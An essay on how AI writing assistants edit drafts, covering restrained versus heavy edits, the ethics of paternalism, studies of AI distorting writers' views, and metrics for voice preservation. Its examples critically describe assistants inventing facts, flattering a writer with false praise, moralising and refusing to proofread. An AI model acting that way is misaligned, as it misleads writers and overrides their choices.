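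Next, the assistant should read the whole draft, because a habit that runs through every paragraph is probably deliberate. Karpo and Chernodub's results are another reason not to give a model isolated sentences. The assistant should then go through the draft sentence by sentence, making a change only if it can say which item on the list allows it. Since cautious models miss errors, it should make a second pass just to look for them.

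After editing, the assistant should show every change, either marked in the text or listed with the old and new wording. The writer can't check the edits from a note that the assistant "improved clarity throughout". In a long document, the assistant can group routine corrections, such as forty missing commas. It should separately list any change to a number, a name, a "not", or a qualifier such as "perhaps" or "most", because these changes are easy to overlook and can change the writer's claim.

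An assistant shouldn't repair a sentence if it can't tell what the sentence means. Copyeditors query the author instead. Suppose a report says that sales "fell by 15% in March and April", which could mean 15% each month or 15% over both. A good copyeditor quotes the words, gives the possible meanings and leaves the text unchanged until the author answers.

Authors can also overrule an editor by writing "stet", Latin for "let it stand", next to a correction. The editor then restores the original wording. An assistant should do the same whenever a writer rejects a change, whatever words they use. It should restore the text exactly, including the punctuation, and keep it in later rounds, even if the writer then asks for a shorter introduction.

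Finally, the assistant should compare the finished text with the writer's first draft, because a comparison with only the previous version won't show a sentence lost several rounds ago. The best tool for this is an ordinary program that lists every difference between two files, since a model may not report a change it made by accident. The assistant should undo any difference that isn't on the list of changes.

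The writer still needs to check the result, because comparing two versions can't show which one is true. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You? (2026)*, people revised drafts a model had written for them to sound more like themselves. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, in one case changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Only the person who was on the call could have caught that mistake. Writing a whole draft requires more guessing than editing one, so the rate for edits should be much lower.

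### Eight errors and a question

Suppose someone is sending a short piece to a village newsletter and asks an assistant to fix the mistakes:

> My uncle Desh repairs accordions in a garage that smells of glue and toast. He has forty of them, and he know each one by it's cough. People drive for hours too see him. Last winter a woman brought in her mothers accordion. She hadn't played since 1998. Desh said it probably wouldnt sing again, and then he fixed it in a afternoon. He wouldn't except any money, but he definately kept the biscuits.

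The draft has eight errors, all of them in spelling, grammar or punctuation. It also has a sentence that is correct but unclear, because "She" could be the woman or her mother. An assistant that overreaches might return this:

> My uncle Desh restores accordions in a garage that smells comfortingly of glue and toast. He has forty and knows each one by its sound, and people travel for hours for his help. Last winter, a woman brought in her late mother's accordion, which had been silent since 1998. Desh warned her that it would never play again, but he restored it in a single afternoon. He refused payment, accepting only a box of biscuits, and was delighted to hear it play.

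The assistant has fixed all eight errors, and the story is still recognisable, so it would probably get a high similarity score. But the new version presents the mother as dead, when she may well be alive and a reader of the newsletter. It also avoids specifying who hadn't played by saying that the accordion had been silent. The writer never claimed that, and someone else could have been playing it for years. The assistant has removed Desh's "probably", so he now makes a confident prediction and gets it wrong. It has also called his forty accordions a "collection", which suggests he kept them for himself.

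The edit has harmed the voice at least as much. An accordion with a cough is funny and exact, but the edit replaces the cough with a "distinctive sound", which could describe many other things. The draft's ending works because it doesn't mention the biscuits until the last word and doesn't explain them. The new version explains them and adds some joy. It also removes all the contractions and adds a dash, much like van Nuenen's rewrites.

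A restrained edit looks like this:

> My uncle Desh repairs accordions in a garage that smells of glue and toast. He has forty of them, and he knows each one by its cough. People drive for hours to see him. Last winter a woman brought in her mother's accordion. She hadn't played since 1998. Desh said it probably wouldn't sing again, and then he fixed it in an afternoon. He wouldn't accept any money, but he definitely kept the biscuits.

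The assistant should send the changes along with it:

| Draft | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| he know | he knows | Verb agreement |
| it's cough | its cough | Possessive, so no apostrophe |
| too see | to see | Wrong word |
| mothers accordion | mother's accordion | Missing apostrophe |
| wouldnt | wouldn't | Missing apostrophe |
| a afternoon | an afternoon | "An" before a vowel sound |
| except | accept | Wrong word |
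| definately | definitely | Spelling |

"He know" is probably a slip and not a dialect form, because this writer has "repairs" and "smells". The table lets the writer object if the assistant has guessed wrong. The assistant also needs to ask about the unclear sentence:

> I corrected eight mistakes and left everything else alone. In "She hadn't played since 1998", is "she" the woman or her mother? I haven't changed that sentence.

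Suppose the writer answers that "She" refers to the mother, and that "definately" should stay because Desh spells it that way on all his receipts. The assistant should change "She" to "Her mother" and restore the misspelling. It can mention that readers who haven't seen Desh's receipts may take the spelling for a typo, since the writer might want to add a few words about them. If the writer would rather leave it as a joke for Desh's customers, the assistant should leave it as it is.

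The finished piece should contain exactly eight changes from the first draft: seven corrections and "Her mother". If there is a ninth, such as a comma after "Last winter", the assistant should undo it. Many editors would add that comma, but the sentence is correct without it, and the writer asked only for mistakes to be fixed.

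## Telling respectful help from paternalism

The writer of the piece about Uncle Desh might see both edits and prefer the heavier one because it sounds like a proper article. If the assistant then argues for keeping the accordion's cough, it might be protecting something the writer will miss later, or it might be telling an adult how to write about their own uncle. Philosophers have long argued about when it is wrong to act for someone's own good. They were mostly thinking of seat belts and medicine, but their distinctions work fairly well for drafts.

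### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for acting paternalistically towards someone: what you do, or decline to do, interferes with their liberty or autonomy; they haven't consented to it; and you do it only because you believe it will make them better off or serve their interests or values. A friend who hides your car keys because you are drunk meets all three conditions, but one who hides them to borrow the car doesn't meet the third.

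Dworkin finds the condition about interference the trickiest, and it is also hard to apply to writing help because an assistant can't stop anyone from writing what they like. In a 1972 paper, Dworkin limited paternalism to interference with "liberty of action", but later definitions, such as the one in *Internal and External Paternalism*, also cover interference with someone's decision-making. The wider definition suits drafts better. If an assistant quietly removes an insult from a letter, the writer is free to put it back but won't, because they don't know it's gone. The removal also meets Dworkin's condition that the person hasn't consented, which covers people who don't know what someone is doing to them.

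Joel Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism concerns when such interference could be justified. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism as the view that paternalism is justifiable only when the person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. A choice might fall short of that if the person doesn't know an important fact. A hard paternalist would sometimes override even a voluntary choice. In John Stuart Mill's standard illustration, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody there can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist might keep holding him back even if he knows and still wants to cross.

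The example depends on nobody being able to warn the man. An assistant can nearly always warn writers, before anyone sends the text, that a sentence may offend or mislead, so even soft paternalism rarely justifies changing the sentence before telling them.

Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist interferes only when someone's method is likely to defeat their own purpose, while a strong paternalist will overrule the purpose too. A joke in a job application may be a mistake about means if the applicant badly wants an interview, but there is no mistake if they would rather not work anywhere that dislikes the joke. An assistant often knows something useful about means, such as how recruiters read applications, but it has much less to contribute on how a person should want to sound.

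### When giving reasons is intrusive

Explaining your concerns and leaving the decision to the writer seems more respectful than changing the text in secret, but George Tsai argued in a 2014 article, *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, that it can still be paternalistic. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out Tsai's conditions: the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence about their own good, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on their thinking before they have had a chance to reason independently.

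In Tsai's example, Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programs in philosophy, and a month to choose between them. That same evening her father, Peter, shows her income statistics, placement data and testimonials, and makes it plain that he wants her to choose law. He does not intend to let her change his mind. Even if everything he tells her is accurate, Claire has lost the chance to think about the question before hearing his answer, and whatever she decides will be partly a response to him.

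An assistant can easily do what Peter did, because it can produce reasons faster than anyone can read them. Someone halfway through the first page of a eulogy might ask for another word for "stubborn" and get the word, followed by six reasons to restructure the eulogy. It is unclear whether an assistant can distrust anyone in Tsai's sense, but the writer may still feel distrusted, and the unrequested advice is intrusive whatever the motive.

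Galley accepts that Peter behaved badly but doubts that Tsai's conditions explain why, since each comes in degrees. All persuasion requires a little distrust, because there is no point in offering evidence to someone you think has already considered it. If Peter had thought Claire might have missed one article, shown it to her tentatively and listened to her reply, he would still have met the conditions, but few people would object. Galley instead blames how much Peter presented, how sure he sounded and his refusal to be persuaded in turn.

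*Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* has other critics. A comment on it, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that persuasion can be disrespectful but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, six reasons would be acceptable to a writer who asked for everything the assistant noticed, but even one would be too many for a writer who asked for none. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the good of their understanding. This describes a student who is still working out a thesis better than someone who wants to post a letter by five.

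Galley argues that withholding reasons can also be paternalistic, so an assistant can't avoid paternalism just by keeping quiet. In one example, a professor called David, on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets a pregnant waitress called Rebecca who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but says nothing because he decides she is incapable of following it. Galley counts this as paternalism, following the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who holds that paternalism need not aim at the other person's welfare. By Dworkin's definition, David is merely condescending, since he isn't staying silent for Rebecca's good. He has insulted her on either definition. An assistant that withheld a serious criticism because it decided the writer couldn't cope with it would be doing something similar.

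### Five ways of helping too much or too little

Suppose the retiring secretary of a community garden writes a final report to the members. It begins, "I have asked this committee to mend the gate for eleven years. They could not organise a sandwich." Later, the secretary admits to using slug pellets and not feeling guilty about it.

The secretary asks for a spelling check, and the assistant changes the line about the sandwich to "Progress has been slow." If the assistant does this to spare the secretary a row with the committee, the change meets all of Dworkin's conditions. It is also hard paternalism, because the secretary must have known the original line was rude.

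The assistant can still be accused of paternalism even if its new sentence is better. Galley borrows an example from Shiffrin in which someone is asking a question at a talk when an excited colleague interrupts with "Isn't this a better way to put the point?" and takes over. The colleague may care only about the quality of the discussion, and may well put the point better. Shiffrin still counts this as paternalism, because the question was the other person's to ask. Dworkin's definition would exclude it, though the person interrupted is unlikely to care which of them is right.

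Moralising is different because it leaves the text alone. Suppose the assistant corrects the spelling and then adds that slug pellets can harm wildlife and that the secretary may wish to consider the message this sends. The remark involves hardly any interference, so it is barely paternalistic by Dworkin's conditions. Tsai's account better explains why the remark grates, because the assistant is suggesting that someone who has gardened for eleven years has never thought about slug pellets. Relevant facts would be more welcome than a moral lesson. If the pellets are now illegal where the secretary lives, for example, the secretary would probably like to know before telling the entire membership about using them.

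An assistant might also refuse to check the spelling because it thinks the secretary will learn more by finding the errors. Shiffrin discusses a close parallel, in which someone refuses to help with another person's carpentry project because they think that person relies too much on help. For Shiffrin, the refusal is paternalistic, even though nobody has a right to free carpentry, because the helper acts on their own judgement about a matter that belongs to the other person. It wouldn't have been paternalistic for the helper to give their reasons and persuade the other person to work alone. The assistant has even less excuse to refuse than the helper, because it has nothing else it needs to do with the time. A college that forbids proofreading so that it can grade students' own work isn't being purely paternalistic, because the rule protects its grades as well as its students. And a student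 who has asked an assistant to make them find their own mistakes has consented to the refusal.

Hiding criticism often looks like the kindest of these acts. The secretary's report is meant to get the members to vote for a new gate, but the request comes on page three, which few of them will reach. When the secretary asks whether the report is any good, the assistant calls it wonderful. Dworkin discusses a doctor who falsely tells a patient that they don't have a fatal disease, to keep them from becoming depressed. The assistant's lie affects a decision as well as a mood, because the secretary will now send out a report that probably won't win the vote. Saying only that the opening is lively would be true but just as misleading. Dworkin thinks that good reasons can sometimes outweigh the wrong of lying, but sparing a writer an hour of moving paragraphs isn't plausibly one of them.

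When a model praises everything because its training rewarded praise, the praise isn't intended for the writer's good. Much flattery is therefore not paternalistic, and it lacks the doctor's one excuse, which was the intention to help the patient.

Finally, the secretary begins almost every paragraph with "Anyway," and asks the assistant to take these out. The assistant removes half and keeps the rest to preserve the secretary's voice. An assistant designed to protect voice is especially likely to make this mistake. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, describes a group of theories on which paternalists go wrong by replacing someone's judgement about what to aim for, or how to achieve it, with their own supposedly better judgement. Here the assistant overruled the secretary's aim, which was to stop sounding like that. It could reasonably mention that some members may be fond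 of the "Anyway"s, but it should then delete them all.

### Writers who prefer the version that misrepresents them

The secretary knew about the "Anyway"s and asked for the change. It is harder to know how to respect a writer who approves a text without realising how it will make them look, or who realises and still approves it.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,939 writers in the United Kingdom. In the main study, 1,501 of them each considered three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models received the rating, the list or the whole paragraph and wrote its own paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to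 edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own.

Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and they can't have done so to save effort, because they had already written their own. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said they did so because it reflected their opinion better.

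A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers left out cases where writers had preferred their own version, so the comparison covers text that people might have sent. Readers' impressions shifted on all 29 dimensions the study measured. The table gives some of these shifts on scales from 0 to 100.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI |
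|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer, and the odds that they took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. The less confident a writer's own paragraph sounded, the more the AI raised the writer's apparent confidence, which made the writers seem more alike. The shifts were about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from, as it usually does when someone asks for help with a draft.

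Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. They needed this comparison because a shift in impressions isn't necessarily a distortion. A confident person who writes hesitantly might come across more accurately with help.

Writers welcomed some of these effects. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their writing seem clearer at 80.8 out of 100. They rated AI making their political views seem more extreme at only 35.0, yet they had mostly accepted paragraphs that tended to have this effect.

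Warning writers about how AI tends to change their writing had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred. In a second study, 669 new writers followed the same procedure, and most had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the warning was that AI tends to make writing clearer, that it tends to make opinions seem more extreme, or both.

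The researchers then tried to fix the model, with another 769 writers. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Reranking, in which the model writes several versions and a program picks one, worked better. The team trained one program to predict how readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (against the proposal) to 100 (for it), and another to predict from a writer's listed reasons how readers would place that writer's own paragraph. If *a* is the prediction for an AI paragraph and *b* the prediction for the writer's own, the difference in extremity is

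*d* = |*a* − 50| − |*b* − 50|

The system generated ten candidates, multiplied the size of *d* by 0.688 if a candidate was more extreme than the writer and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, and chose the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of change. Suppose a writer's own paragraph would score 70. A candidate at 80 gets 10 × 0.688, or 6.88, while one at 62 gets 8 × 0.448, or about 3.6, so the system chooses the milder one. (A candidate at 30 would score a perfect zero while arguing the opposite case, but a model that has the writer's reasons is unlikely to produce one.)

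Reranking cut the exaggeration of people's views by 54.6%. It also lowered how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Readers tend to see forceful writers as clear and confident, so making the paragraphs less extreme also removed some of the clarity and confidence that people had liked.

These preferences also matter for readers. In two further experiments, readers entrusted slightly more of their money to AI-assisted writers and moved slightly further towards the opinions in AI-assisted paragraphs. Both effects were larger for paragraphs where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and the gain in persuasion disappeared where it had changed them least.

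The studies, which used models from mid-2025, leave room for doubt about what the writers wanted. Nobody was going to read their paragraphs as a neighbour or an employer would, so seeming extreme had no consequences for them. More importantly, the warnings described a general tendency and never pointed to a phrase in the paragraph on the screen, so a writer could believe the warning and still conclude that this paragraph was fine. Writers also had to choose between two whole paragraphs. Someone who chose the AI's version for its clarity had to accept its extremity too, so the choice doesn't show that they wanted to sound extreme.

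### Feeling that a text is yours

Writers may not notice how much of an AI's style remains in their text, even when they care about sounding like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people chose writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some texts unaided and edited AI drafts for the others. On an automated measure of stylistic similarity, editing moved the drafts towards each person's own writing but left them considerably closer to the AI's. A person's edited drafts even resembled other people's edited drafts more than that person's unaided work.

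The participants thought their edited drafts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the AI's draft unedited.

The participants may have missed AI habits that a friend would notice. Or the program may have detected features that nobody cares about, in which case the participants were right. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right. It also compared each person's edited texts with unaided texts on different subjects, which could make the gap look bigger than it was. The researchers considered tools that would point out traces of AI style, but warned that these could encroach on people's autonomy by prescribing what it means to sound like themselves. It would be strange for an assistant to tell a groom that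 his vows don't sound like him when he thinks they do.

The feeling of ownership is also easy to influence. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote a business email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach, then rated how far each text felt like their own on a seven-point scale. Compared with the email, the proposal scored about 1.0 point lower and the cover letter about 0.85 lower, although both took less mental effort. Everyone wrote the email without help, so part of the difference could come from the kind of text. Calling the AI a coach didn't seem to increase the feeling of ownership much.

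Half the participants, chosen at random, supplied a sample of their writing, and the AI imitated its style. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than that of the others, even though the AI's share of their finished text was about five percentage points larger. An assistant could therefore make people feel more like the author of a text while leaving them less to decide. That may be harmless, since a suggestion that fits the writer's voice is a better suggestion.

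Good imitation doesn't amount to consent either, because an AI can reproduce an author's voice without the author having agreed to any of the sentences. The University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI on particular authors' books. Expert readers often preferred the results to professional writers' imitations, for style as well as quality.

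### Carver's second thoughts

The short-story writer Raymond Carver famously agreed to an edit and regretted it. In 1980 he gave a manuscript to Gordon Lish, his editor at Knopf. Carver's letters, some of which *The New Yorker* published in 2007, show him encouraging Lish that May to take a pencil to the stories if it would make them better. Lish cut the manuscript by more than half and rewrote several endings. When Carver saw the result in July, he wrote to Lish, begging him to stop the book and saying that his sanity was at stake, but within days he gave in. Knopf published the stories in 1981 as *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love*, and critics admired the spare style that Lish had done much to create.

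Carver later published a much fuller version of one of the stories as "A Small, Good Thing", and insisted on lighter editing for his next book. His original manuscript appeared as *Beginners* in 2009, two decades after his death.

In May, Raymond Carver agreed to let his editor, Gordon Lish, make edits he hadn't seen. Lish couldn't tell from permission to improve the stories how much Carver was willing to lose, just as an assistant can't tell this from "make this better." Carver was better informed when he consented again in July, but Lish had championed his work for years and the book was already being prepared for publication, so refusing would have been difficult. Neither consent is good evidence that he wanted the stories in that form. The book's success doesn't show that he did either, because readers can admire a voice that isn't the author's.

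Carver's experience is only partly comparable to being edited by an AI assistant. He hated the edit when he first saw it, while most of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study liked theirs. An assistant also has no power over anyone's career. But Carver could restore his story because the original still existed, and someone who has pasted an AI's version over their only draft can't do that.

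### Whether to honor the choice

One response to this evidence is that a writer who knows what the AI has done and still prefers its version should have it. A nervous speaker who rehearses until the nerves don't show isn't deceiving anyone in a way that matters, and a hesitant writer may want confident prose for the same reason. Even soft paternalism requires a helper to accept a voluntary, informed choice.

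The opposing view is that an assistant should protect a writer's voice by default, because accepting an edit is weak evidence that the writer endorses it. People leave most AI text unedited and accept effects they say they dislike. They also can't always tell an edited AI draft from their own style, and some will change their minds, as Carver did. On this view, a company that cites its users' preferences is relying on choices its product has shaped. It also has a commercial reason to cite those preferences. Röttger and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to reduce an assistant's distortion if people then like the assistant less.

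This argument shows that acceptance can mislead, but it could easily justify too much. Pope accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. Anyone who wants to protect voice could do the same by deciding that polished text is so seductive that nobody accepts it voluntarily. No writer could then choose the polished version, however well they understood it.

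For most drafts, the two views can be combined. An assistant has to produce something before it knows what the writer will like, so it needs a default. That default should be to stay close to the writer's own wording. Lighter editing is the safer guess here too, especially since a writer who gets too much polish may never notice. The default applies only until the writer has seen the alternatives and chosen.

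The views conflict over features such as reranking, where a company changes what everyone receives. A company could defend reranking as weak paternalism, since writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme. But they also wanted to be clear, and reranking made them a little less clear, so the company would be deciding for them how to weigh one aim against the other. Reranking seems acceptable if the company tells people about the setting and lets them turn it off. Telling them needn't make the setting useless. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default remained just as effective when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect.

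An informed choice should also be based on better information than a warning that AI "tends to" do something. The assistant can show the two versions of a sentence side by side and point out that the writer's "I'm not convinced" has become "I firmly oppose". Röttger and colleagues didn't test this, and it might change no more minds than their warnings did. But if the comparison doesn't change the writer's mind, the assistant will have much less reason to think that the writer has overlooked something.

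None of this applies to facts. A writer can decide to sound more formal than they are, but preferring a sentence doesn't make it true. The assistant may also have a reason to object for the readers' sake rather than the writer's, such as when an edit would make a reference letter more persuasive by making a slight acquaintance sound like a close colleague.

### Tests of respect

These arguments suggest five questions about any piece of help. Did the writer ask for it? Can they see it? Can they undo it? Has the assistant explained it? Does the assistant stop when the writer says no?

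A request is the clearest form of consent, but it only covers what the writer could reasonably have expected. Carver invited his editor to use a pencil, which didn't obviously include permission to cut half the book. Zhang and colleagues' text editor shows a suggestion only when the writer clicks a button, and each suggestion is at most one sentence, so writers know roughly what they are asking for. An unrequested comment can still be respectful if it is important enough to justify the interruption, but changing the text without being asked is much harder to defend.

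A writer can only accept or refuse a change they can see. The same editor shows suggestions in grey and turns them black once the writer accepts them. The writer can therefore tell which words are the AI's when deciding, but not the next morning, when they may be better able to judge. Zhang and colleagues propose adding lasting marks in a later version, and a running measure of how much of the draft came from the AI. Writers should be able to switch these off, since some will find them useful and others will feel watched. The experiment didn't compare the editor with a version that lacked its controls, so it can't show how much any of them helps.

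Writers sometimes change their minds after accepting an edit, as Carver did, so they need to be able to undo it later. The assistant should keep the first draft intact, even after the window closes, and let the writer restore one sentence without losing the other edits.

A short explanation gives the writer something to disagree with. It separates an attempt to persuade from Shiffrin's blunt refusal to help with the carpentry. But as Peter showed, a helper can explain too much. A reason for every comma would distract the writer from the one change they ought to think about.

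The assistant should drop the matter when the writer declines, because an assistant trying to protect someone's voice can most easily end up overriding them by persisting. If the secretary has said to delete the "Anyway"s, asking again in the next round would suggest that the first answer didn't count.

An assistant could pass most of these tests and still be tiresome. The lecture about slug pellets was unsolicited, but it was visible, left the text unchanged, came with a reason and would have stopped if the secretary had objected. The tests detect control better than they detect condescension, which depends more on what the assistant assumes about the writer.

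The writer who preferred the heavier edit of the piece about Uncle Desh should therefore get it, with its inventions removed and a note:

> Here's the more formal version. I took out three things you never told me: that the woman's mother is dead, that Desh was certain the accordion was beyond repair, and that he was delighted to hear it play. I also left out the cough, which I think readers would enjoy. It would fit in the second sentence if you want it back. Your own draft is underneath, with only the mistakes corrected.

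If the writer answers "no cough, thanks", the assistant should leave it out and not mention it again.

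## Measuring whether the voice survived

The person who wrote about Uncle Desh can judge an edit by reading it. A company deciding whether to release a new version of its assistant can't read every draft, so it needs measurements. Some work on a single draft, while others need hundreds. A program can calculate many of them by comparing the text before and after editing, but the comparison only shows how much changed, not whether the writer minds.

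### Counting changed words

The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by length allows comparisons between long and short drafts:

normalised edit distance = words inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer text

The draft about Desh has 74 words, and the restrained edit replaces eight of them, so its distance from the draft is 8 ÷ 74, or 0.11. The heavier edit has 82 words and needs 44 changes, so its distance is 44 ÷ 82, or 0.54. These figures ignore capitals and punctuation, so adding a dash would not increase the distance.

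Any draft with errors needs some changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), a study of AI models repairing computer code, therefore subtracts the distance of the smallest correct repair from the edit's total distance. By that method, the heavier edit has an excess of 0.43 (0.54 − 0.11), and the restrained edit has none.

Edit distance treats all words alike. Deleting "probably" from Desh's prediction changes what he said but adds only about 0.01, while moving the sentence about people driving for hours to the end adds about 0.19 without changing a word. The total also doesn't show where the changes are. *MixDetect* (2026) separates the scope of AI editing from its intensity and multiplies them to get the overall amount. Lightly editing half of a text (0.5 × 0.2) gives the same total as completely replacing a tenth of it (0.1 × 1), but that tenth may have contained the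 only joke.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares vocabulary instead. For each word, let *p* be its share of all the words in the draft, *q* its share in the edit, and *m* the average of the two. Adding up over every word in either text,

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* ÷ *m*)

A word missing from one text contributes nothing to that text's sum. The result is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The restrained edit scores 0.10 and the heavier one 0.37. Some software reports the square root, which would turn 0.10 into about 0.3, so these figures may not be comparable with the 0.2 to 0.3 that Abdulhai and colleagues found for students' own revisions.

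This measure ignores word order. If an assistant changed "the perks do not outweigh the cons" to "the cons do not outweigh the perks", the divergence would be zero.

### Looking for the writer's style

Cohen's *d* shows how far a habit, such as using contractions, has shifted across a collection of texts:

*d* = (average after editing − average before) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely figures vary, and researchers can calculate *d* using either the variation among stories or the variation among the changes to them. Suppose that stories average three contractions per 100 words before editing and two afterwards. If the stories' contraction rates have a standard deviation of 2, *d* is −0.5. But if nearly every story loses about one contraction per 100 words, the losses might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and dividing by that gives −2. Van Nuenen used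 the first method for vocabulary and punctuation and the second for contractions, pronouns and emotional words, so the study's overall averages mix two scales.

A large *d* doesn't mean readers would notice the change. In van Nuenen's rewrites, average word length rose by 8.5%, with a *d* of 1.50, while contractions fell by 31%, with a *d* of only −0.48. Most readers would probably notice the missing contractions first. Drafts can also change when *d* is zero, because an assistant that adds contractions to formal drafts and removes them from chatty ones may leave the average unchanged.

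For a single draft, the writer's other work is a better comparison. If Desh's relative averages four contractions per 100 words, with a standard deviation of one, then the heavier edit, which has none, is four standard deviations below their average.

A fixed list of style markers may miss AI editing altogether. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that 14 such markers separated AI-edited text from AI-generated text well, but were much less effective at separating it from human writing. Detectors built on neural networks did better. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, also report that AI-edited text can be distinguished from both human and AI-generated text. A detector might help when the first draft is missing, but detecting AI editing doesn't show that the author is no longer recognisable in the text.

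A matching test comes closer to that question. The researcher measures the style of each edited text, finds the original with the most similar style, and checks whether it is the right one:

match rate = edited texts matched to their own source ÷ all edited texts

Van Nuenen tried this with 300 stories, where guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. The match rate was 14.3% for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 1.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A second method, based on the frequency of common words, gave similar results.

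The rate depends on how many originals there are to choose from, since finding one story among 300 is harder than finding it among ten. It also depends on length, and these stories were short. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for a human copyeditor's versions of the same stories. If the program could match 90% of those to their originals, 14.3% would be very poor, but if it could match only 20%, the program itself would account for much of the failure.

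### Checking the meaning

Researchers usually test whether meaning has survived by turning each text into an embedding and measuring the angle between the two lists of numbers. If the lists are *u* and *v*, then

similarity = Σ *uᵢvᵢ* ÷ (√Σ *uᵢ*² × √Σ *vᵢ*²)

Identical texts score 1, but the score can stay high even when an edit reverses an important claim.

Laban and colleagues' scoring rules avoid this by weighing the parts of a document separately. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%, and rewriting 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score. Nobody has written such rules for a piece about an uncle, however.

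For one draft, a person can list the claims and check each one. Two of the claims in Desh's piece are that "She" hadn't played since 1998 and that Desh thought the accordion probably wouldn't sing again. The heavier edit changes both, and adds that the mother is dead and that Desh was delighted.

| Measure | Restrained edit | Heavier edit |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised edit distance | 0.11 | 0.54 |
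| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Contractions kept | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claims added or altered | 0 | At least 4 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The two edits tie on the last row, so a test that only counted corrected errors would rate them equally.

### Why grammar research favors precision

Research on grammar correction counts unnecessary edits as well as missed errors, by comparing the assistant's edits with an expert's corrections. The usual way to combine precision (*P*, the share of edits that were needed) and recall (*R*, the share of needed edits that the assistant made) is

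F0.5 = 1.25*PR* ÷ (0.25*P* + *R*)

The 0.5 means that recall counts half as much as precision in the formula. According to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), the standard tests use this weighting because suggesting a wrong change is worse than overlooking an error. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) says that a system should suggest a correction only when it is quite sure. A missed error leaves the draft no worse than before, but a wrong correction adds a mistake to a correct sentence.

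Suppose one assistant makes 20 edits to Desh's draft, including seven of the eight corrections the draft needs. Another makes six edits, five of which are needed.

| | Edits | Needed | *P* | *R* | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.40 |
| Second assistant | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.625 | 0.78 |

The second assistant scores much higher, although it leaves three errors in the draft and the first leaves one. This result depends on the weighting: a formula that treated recall as twice as important as precision would put the first assistant ahead, 0.67 to 0.66. That might suit someone submitting a form that a clerk will reject for any mistake. For a piece in the writer's own voice, 13 unnecessary edits are far worse than two more typos.

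F0.5 still counts every unnecessary edit equally, so adding a harmless comma after "Last winter" lowers the score as much as deleting "probably". The score also depends on what counts as one edit. Replacing "to see him" with "for his help" changes three words but is a single decision. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) warns that counting each small operation separately can inflate the number of revisions and misrepresent their purpose.

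The expert's list of corrections can also treat an author's deliberate choice as an error. The restrained edit makes all eight corrections and nothing else, so it scores a perfect 1. If the writer then explains that "definately" was deliberate, only seven of the eight edits were needed, and the score for the same text falls to 0.90.

Researchers should publish precision and recall along with the combined score, F0.5, because two assistants with the same F0.5 could feel very different to use. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a setting that controls how readily a model makes edits. Adjusting it raised precision by up to 11.75 points, but F0.5 changed far less because recall fell.

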